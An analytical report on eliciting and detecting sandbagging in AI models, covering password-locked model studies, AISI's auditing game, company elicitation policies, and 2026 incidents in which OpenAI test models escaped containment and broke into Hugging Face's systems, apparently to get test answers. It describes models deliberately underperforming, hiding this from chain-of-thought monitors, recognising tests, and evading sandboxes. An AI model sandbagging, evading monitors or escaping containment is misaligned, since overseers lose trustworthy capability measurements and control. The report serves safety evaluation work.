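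A model might sandbag to avoid the safeguards that a high score would trigger. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also lists causes that don't require the model to scheme. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail safety tests. A shallow attempt at unlearning could suppress an ability without removing it. Training a model not to refuse, as developers do to make helpful-only models, could remove only the open refusals, so that the model gives poor answers instead.

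### Hiding a skill behind a password

To find out whether a method recovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. The score with the password shows how much there was to recover:

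share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues mostly used models with 7 billion parameters, which they tested on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

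Bad examples limited how much ability fine-tuning recovered, however many were used. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

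The researchers also tried reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct solutions to reinforce.

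### Comparing the methods

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tried several methods on password-locked models, including putting worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning. According to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), the methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. Supervised fine-tuning has since become the most widely adopted method for recovering withheld abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

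Some newer methods change a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses about 40 pairs of recordings of this activity, each pairing a recording of the model answering honestly with one of it sandbagging. The researchers could get the honest recordings by supplying the password or an honest prompt. An evaluator with a suspect model would first have to find conditions under which it answers honestly, and would have no password to confirm that they had succeeded.

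### AISI's auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested whether evaluators could recover hidden abilities without that knowledge. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The researchers made both by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to imitate a much smaller Llama model unless it received a password. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. Oak's "password" was an unusual indentation in the description of its tools.

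The other three models were honest, but they had features meant to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, suspecting all three honest models and judging only Cedar, a dishonest one, fit to deploy. They suspected Yew partly because they expected it to perform better, not knowing that it was a small model. A developer could make the same mistake when checking for sandbagging by comparing a new model's scores with the trend in earlier models' scores.

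They then had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They correctly identified Cedar and became less suspicious of Maple, but changed their minds about Oak, which they had originally got right. That left them with two correct answers out of five. They had run out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges, the only test on which it was sandbagging.

The table combines what the investigators found during the game with results from later analysis.

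| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious errors with tools | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Smaller gains than some honest models | A gain of 8 points on hacking | Gains often as large as the sandbaggers' |
| Probes for deception | A strong signal | No useful signal | False alarms, some from double negatives |
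| Training on one example from the same test | Full recovery | Full recovery, in the later analysis | Sometimes a gain of about 10 points, and more at tic-tac-toe |
| Training on an example from another test | Large gains in most cases | Almost no gain on hacking | Some gains |
| Training against refusals | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Training on one correct example from the same test was the only method that fully recovered both models' hidden abilities. It also raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small Llama model, which the investigators knew to be honest, gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the example's moves.

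These gains make it hard to identify a sandbagger by how much its score rises. Oak was hiding 13 points of hacking ability, only slightly more than some honest models gained. When the researchers trained Oak on one hacking example after the game, its score rose by about 36 points. By the formula above, the training recovered 277% of the ability hidden behind the password, so most of the rise came from something else. Oak may have learned something new, or the training may have brought out skill that the password didn't.

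The procedure may also have inflated the gains. The investigators trained each model on its example many times and kept the version that improved most on the test. Selecting versions this way favours lucky scores, whether or not the model is sandbagging.

The false alarms matter less if the evaluator only wants to know how dangerous the model could be. The evaluator can train every model on good examples and use the higher of its scores before and after training, without deciding whether the original was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now. The developer still needs to know whether the model was underperforming on purpose, because a model that deceives its evaluators may be dangerous in other ways.

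A developer can't assume that a helpful-only model will do its best on a weapons test just because it has stopped refusing. Training against refusals brought them close to zero but didn't raise Cedar's or Oak's scores, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had more success, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often trained models on material much closer to the test.

The game is too small to show how often any of these methods would catch a sandbagger. It had one team of investigators and, even counting the practice round, only ten models.

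### Planted concealment may be easier to remove

In all these experiments, the researchers trained the models to hide their abilities, so a little more training may undo this unusually easily. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models of 18 million parameters, which had to apply a series of simple functions to numbers. They locked some models from the start of training and others only at the end. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not very much.

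A large model that came to sandbag without anyone intending it could differ from a password-locked model in more important ways. Its behaviour might depend on many features of its situation, whereas a password-locked model can follow one simple rule. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to do especially well on the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to bring back.

Planted concealment could instead be harder to detect than concealment a model develops on its own. Cedar learned directly to imitate a weaker model, so it never had to reason about when or how to fail. A model that worked this out for itself might do so in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, where a monitor could catch it. In the practice round, one model that had learned from examples produced under instructions to underperform sometimes made obviously intentional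 errors.

### Good examples may not exist

The investigators in AISI's game took their examples from a version of Claude Opus 4, which was more capable than any of the models they were testing. A company testing its most capable model often won't have a better one to take examples from. Examples from human experts could hold back a model that is better than the experts, as Llama 7B's examples held back the locked models. For open-ended research, nobody may know what a perfect answer looks like. Examples written by a person or another model can also disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of working through a problem.

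Even fine-tuning on good examples may not expose the ability if the model can tell that it didn't write them. In an essay for Redwood Research, Clymer warns that a model might imitate good answers during training and go back to underperforming when it writes its own. The evaluator could make this harder by replacing scattered parts of the model's own answers with human text, so that the model can't predict which parts it will have to write. They could also check for a widening gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them, which could be a sign that it is withholding the ability.

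If there are no good examples, the evaluator may have to use reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues' results imply that a low score after reinforcement learning does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

### A model may withhold on only a few tasks

Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a locked model on one subject usually unlocked its abilities in others, even when each subject had its own password. But training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by seven points without raising its hacking score.

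The results probably differ because Greenblatt's models were already underperforming on the subject used for training, so the training had something to correct, whereas Oak was not sandbagging on the reasoning problems. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that training their models on subjects outside the original locking was not very effective. So an evaluator who doesn't know where a model is sandbagging has to train it on every kind of task that matters.

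Fine-tuning is especially likely to miss a withheld ability when examples are scarce. Suppose a model withholds its ability on 2 of 50 dangerous tasks, each requiring a different skill, and the evaluator can get examples for only 16 of the 50. If the evaluator picks the 16 at random, there is a 46% chance that they include neither of the two. The training could then raise the average score and still leave the most important abilities hidden. It would be better to get examples for the tasks that would most affect the decision about release.

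### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Mythos Preview by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 test transcripts. According to the online summary *Sandbagging*, 597 came from a helpful-only version on biology tasks and 403 from the final model on other tasks. Sonnet scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. This could catch clumsy sandbagging, but AISI's investigators also used AI agents to read transcripts and found nothing suspicious about Cedar.

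In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging". This is mildly reassuring about the model's behavior in use, but monitoring can only detect sandbagging that leaves visible signs, and it doesn't recover a hidden ability the way fine-tuning can.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Astra was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. These results give less reason to expect that a model sandbagging without being pushed to would reveal it in its reasoning.

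These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that it can hide sandbagging, but not that it does so unprompted. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

*Propensities Please* describes a test of whether a model is willing to sandbag that doesn't require researchers to know the model's true ability. The researchers give the model harmless data-analysis questions and tell it that these questions stand in for a test of whether it could falsify research. They also tell it that it has answered 10 correctly so far, and that models with more than 10 correct answers are trained to remove the ability. If the model then does worse because it believes this, it is willing to sandbag, but the result doesn't show whether it has sandbagged on any particular real test.

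To sandbag only on tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to do this more than earlier models. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated scenarios designed to reveal bad behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might try harder, do worse or behave no differently. Anthropic could look for underperformance by training a copy of Mythos 5.2 on correct examples from each test, but it would have to allow for the gains that an honest model would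 also make from this training.

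## How much elicitation is enough, and who checks?

Fine-tuning a copy of a model on correct examples from every dangerous-capability test, as Anthropic could do with Mythos 5.2, takes staff time, computing power and weeks of a release schedule, so an evaluator has to stop at some point. The usual standard is to get as much out of the model as the attackers in the threat model could.

### Matching the attacker

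OpenAI adopted this standard in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It aims to approximate the full ability that the attacker in its threat model could extract from the model it plans to release. Testers use the most capable settings, a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the tests, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". How much further they go depends on the access attackers will have. OpenAI gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it will release.

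For a closed model, testers have to remove refusals but don't necessarily have to train the model in a dangerous skill. This makes sense only if the weights are secure, because someone who stole them could fine-tune the model freely. The amount of testing therefore depends partly on how good OpenAI thinks its security is.

The company regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may get out of the model later. It promises to allow for this uncertainty, watch for new techniques and retest as needed, but it doesn't say how large the allowance will be or set a schedule for retesting. For models that might sandbag, it proposes either elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or a cautious upper bound on the score.

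OpenAI's rules leave a gap for its own later changes to a model. If it lets customers fine-tune a model, or releases the weights, it may have to assess the model again. But when OpenAI itself fine-tunes or distils a model it had found to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its ability has risen significantly. This is reasonable if testers had already fine-tuned the original and it stayed below High, but if they had only removed its refusals, nobody has measured what fine-tuning adds.

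An outside attacker is also the wrong standard for judging the harm a model might do inside the company. OpenAI's research set-ups can be larger than anything it offers the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026, in Japanese) reports that OpenAI assembled a team of 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Few attackers could afford that. Testers would have to match OpenAI's researchers to judge what such a system might do to the company's own network.

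### How other rules compare

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 also used realistic attackers as the standard for elicitation. Evaluators had to assume that someone might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one built around regular risk reports. Its September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1 are a better guide to its current practice than the old policy. Some of the biology scores in those tests came from a helpful-only snapshot.

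Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, calls for testing with suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests cover the systems people are likely to build with a model. This allows fine-tuning but does not require it.

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do and reduces the risk of sandbagging. The Code lists fine-tuning as one possible method, along with prompting, scaffolds, tools and more computing power during the test. An evaluator who left out fine-tuning would have to argue that the test still matched what attackers could do.

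California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the law has no rule on elicitation.

| Rule | How much elicitation | Fine-tuning before the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | What the attacker in the threat model could extract | Expected if OpenAI will release the weights |
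| Anthropic, 2024 policy (since replaced) | What a realistic attacker could extract | Required at a basic level |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Enough to cover systems likely to be built with the model | Permitted |
| EU Code of Practice | State of the art, and at least what relevant attackers could do | Permitted, and required in effect if attackers could do it |
| California's law | Left to the developer | Silent |

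California enforces whatever a company has published, so the wording of the published document matters. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as its official framework under California's law and its public summary for the EU Code. The sections on analysing and accepting risk repeat that one round of elicitation gives a lower bound, and add that OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI does not repeat the more exact commitments on refusals, scaffolds and fine-tuning from its older Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Its most specific promises about elicitation are therefore in the voluntary document, where a regulator would find them harder to enforce.

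### The case for going further

The rival view is that a developer should draw out as much of a model's ability as it can, regardless of who the expected attacker is. Adler comes close to this view in arguing that every leading company should train versions of its models for specific dangerous tasks.

One reason is that threat models and safety margins go out of date. A developer that has matched only today's attackers' methods will have to repeat the work as those methods improve, and may not notice when. If the weights leaked, a developer that had tested only with prompts would have to find out what fine-tuning adds while other people were already fine-tuning the model.

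A maximal test is also more useful than a matched one because its results can cover several threat models. A developer that records the model's score with prompts alone, with a better scaffold and after fine-tuning can estimate both what customers could do with the model and what someone who stole it could do. A test designed for a lone amateur can't provide the second estimate. If the model stays below the threshold even after the most thorough fine-tuning the developer can manage, disagreements about who the attacker is matter much less.

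However, "as much as it can" is a poor rule for comparing companies. A developer with ten times the budget would measure a higher score for the same model and might have to add safeguards that its rival could skip. The maximal score can also exaggerate the risk from the people a threshold covers. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns novices, and a novice can't run a million-dollar training programme. If a company sets its filters by that score, it may block a lot of harmless work, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 before it loosened the biology safeguards.

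A maximally elicited model is also dangerous to keep. The developer has to guard the weights of a model trained for hacking or weapons work and may have to supervise it closely during tests.

For open-weight models the two standards are nearly the same, because the attacker could be anybody. For closed models, a company needs both tests, because it can use different standards for different decisions. It should decide how well to protect the weights using the score a capable thief could reach by fine-tuning, and how strict to make its filters using the score a determined customer could reach without the weights. It doesn't have to assume that every customer has the capabilities of a state weapons programme.

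### Testing costs, and assuming the worst

METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do enough elicitation within a month. Companies now often release new versions too quickly to take a month over each one. OpenAI gave more frequent releases as a reason for relying on automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and checking them with occasional "deep dives". A deep dive might include attacks by human experts, tests by outside organisations or a study in a real laboratory.

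For each automated test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that may mean the model has reached a dangerous level. If the model scores below these thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it isn't High or Critical and recommend no further action. This saves a lot of work, but it makes elicitation in the automated tests especially important. If a poor scaffold keeps the score too low, the group may never order the deep dive that would have exposed the problem.

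A developer can also skip part of the argument by assuming that the model has crossed the threshold and spending the effort on safeguards. OpenAI has done this several times, and its governance framework describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A short Bloomberg item from December, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk.

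Whether building safeguards straight away is cheaper than more testing depends on how likely the tests are to clear the model. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 70% chance its model is below the threshold. The safeguards would cost $5 million and another round of elicitation $2 million. If that round would reliably clear a model that really is below the threshold, it saves an expected 0.7 × $5 million, or $3.5 million, which is more than it costs. If it would clear only half of such models, because a low score is hard to trust, the expected saving falls to $1.75 million, and the developer should build the safeguards straight away. This calculation leaves out the harm from wrongly clearing a dangerous model, which is a further reason for caution.

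As models become more capable, it gets harder to show that they are below the High threshold, because they score closer to it and may be better at sandbagging. The case for assuming that a model is High therefore gets stronger. But the developer still has to watch for the Critical threshold, where much stricter rules apply, and assuming that every model is High doesn't show which ones are close to Critical.

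OpenAI reached that point with Astra in August 2026. Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. The company tightened security and expanded its safeguard tests before it had finished measuring the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also pause internal activities that didn't meet the stricter security requirements. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

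The assumption was right in this case, and it gave OpenAI a head start on the safeguards, but it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards and security would be. Instead, it paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. That is consistent with the rule only if OpenAI had already decided what those controls had to achieve.

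### The danger of testing without safeguards

In a pre-mitigation test of hacking ability, evaluators instruct a capable model with reduced refusals to attack something. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested under these conditions left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) believes they were trying to get the answers to the test.

To estimate the models' maximal ability, OpenAI had left off the filters it uses in its products. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) likewise reported that the company had reduced the safeguards intentionally. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated and encrypted.

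The incident is a serious objection to careless elicitation, but it doesn't show that evaluators should leave refusals in place. OpenAI could have kept other protections without lowering the score, such as a monitor that alerts staff when the model leaves the test environment but ignores attacks on the intended target. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main reinforcement-learning runs, and it didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools.

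OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, describes what the company changed:

- Code written by a model has to run in stronger isolation, and a single security failure should no longer be enough for a model to reach the internet.
- Monitoring covers every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run that involves tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers any use of tools.
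- If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
- OpenAI's own models continuously attack the test environment to look for weaknesses.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed the work case by case before restarting it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still queued to move to the new environment, with safety work first.

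Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore have about 83% of it left for the model under test. At AISI's illustrative rate of 5.4 points per doubling of the token budget, the score would fall by about 1.4 points. That is a small loss for a test of hacking ability, and the evaluator can add it to the safety margin.

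A model tested offline may score well below what it could do for an attacker with internet access. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, browsing accounted for a good part of the biology gain. Evaluators can give the model saved copies of web pages, which would help with biology questions, and build imitation companies for it to attack. But they can't easily reproduce the variety of real systems online, so the safety margin has to allow for the capability that offline testing removes.

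A real failure soon tested the new controls. On 20 September, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞, which cites OpenAI's account. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, staff should have paused the job much sooner. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

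By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had automated more of the response. The system stops a job if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. A central control can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. According to the summary of the statement in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

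The statement divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI has to review both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment training to prevent harm. Most pre-mitigation testing belongs in this stage. OpenAI can't rely on a helpful-only model to refuse harmful requests, so that model needs the strongest containment, even if the company plans to release a much safer version.

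In August, OpenAI also said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the change more broadly, as a rewrite of the company's whole rulebook. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any leading reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear companies use. Developers could usefully write one before a large pre-mitigation test too, since the July models escaped while they were being evaluated.

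### What an outsider needs to check a score

To check whether a developer tried hard enough to elicit a model's dangerous capabilities, an outside evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse, like the GPT-6.2 Astra variants that OpenAI gave SecureBio.

Outside evaluators also need to be able to fine-tune the model. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2, it could send the model requests but couldn't retrain it. An outsider with only that access can try to beat the developer's score with better prompts and scaffolds, but can't check for an ability that only training would expose. The developer can allow fine-tuning without handing over the weights by running the training on its own computers, using examples the outsider supplies, and letting the outsider test the result.

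The outsider may not need to read every transcript to check for spurious failures. If a model fails 150 of 200 tasks, the outsider can read a random 30 of the failures. If none of the 30 is spurious, the outsider can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all the failures are. At most about 14 more tasks would then count as successes, raising the score from 25% to 32%. This is a quick check for refusals, broken tools and unfinished work. It wouldn't catch a model that deliberately gives plausible wrong answers, so it can't replace fine-tuning.

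The last requirement is a threshold fixed before the test. Otherwise a company can look at the scores and then decide what would have counted as dangerous. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds in advance, but it declined to share them when METR reviewed the gpt-oss study. Before the test, a company worried about revealing too much could give its thresholds to a government institute or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that lists them. If the company later released the document, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the thresholds hadn't changed.

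Developers have some good reasons to restrict this access. Transcripts of weapons tests may contain dangerous information, and a helpful-only model in the wrong hands would defeat the purpose of the safeguards. Outsiders can avoid much of this risk by doing their checks on the company's premises. They would still need to be free to publish their conclusions, including any finding that the developer stopped elicitation too early.

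### Who checks at present

OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversees them depend on how hard the testers tried. Accounts differ on who now does that work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI's framework gives outsiders no right to test a model. The company works with third parties "when available and feasible", if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. It bases that decision partly on its own scores, which may be too low because its elicitation was too weak. Requiring outside tests for every major release would remove that problem. The EU Code comes closer to this. Its signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies, such as when the model is no riskier than one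 already assessed.

Outside ratings mostly cover what companies have promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. SaferAI, the research group behind the rating, considers whether a company justifies its claim that its elicitation is thorough enough to match likely attackers. This pushes companies to write better rules, but a good rule isn't evidence that testers followed it. OpenAI's 2023 framework would have done well on this point, yet the company's system cards give little sign that it regularly did the fine-tuning it had promised.

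Investigations after an incident can go deeper. METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's models behaved in July and published their own report. OpenAI had agreed beforehand that the two groups would disclose the terms and scope of their work. But they were explaining something that had already gone wrong, whereas an outsider who checks elicitation has to look for an ability that may never have appeared.

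In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that embeds outside researchers in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The researchers get a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, with procedures for talking to employees, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This arrangement would suit a review of transcripts and fine-tuning experiments well.

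Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Its stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which bear on whether a model would do harm and whether anyone would stop it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments, but the company's summary of the pilot doesn't mention checking the pre-mitigation scores.
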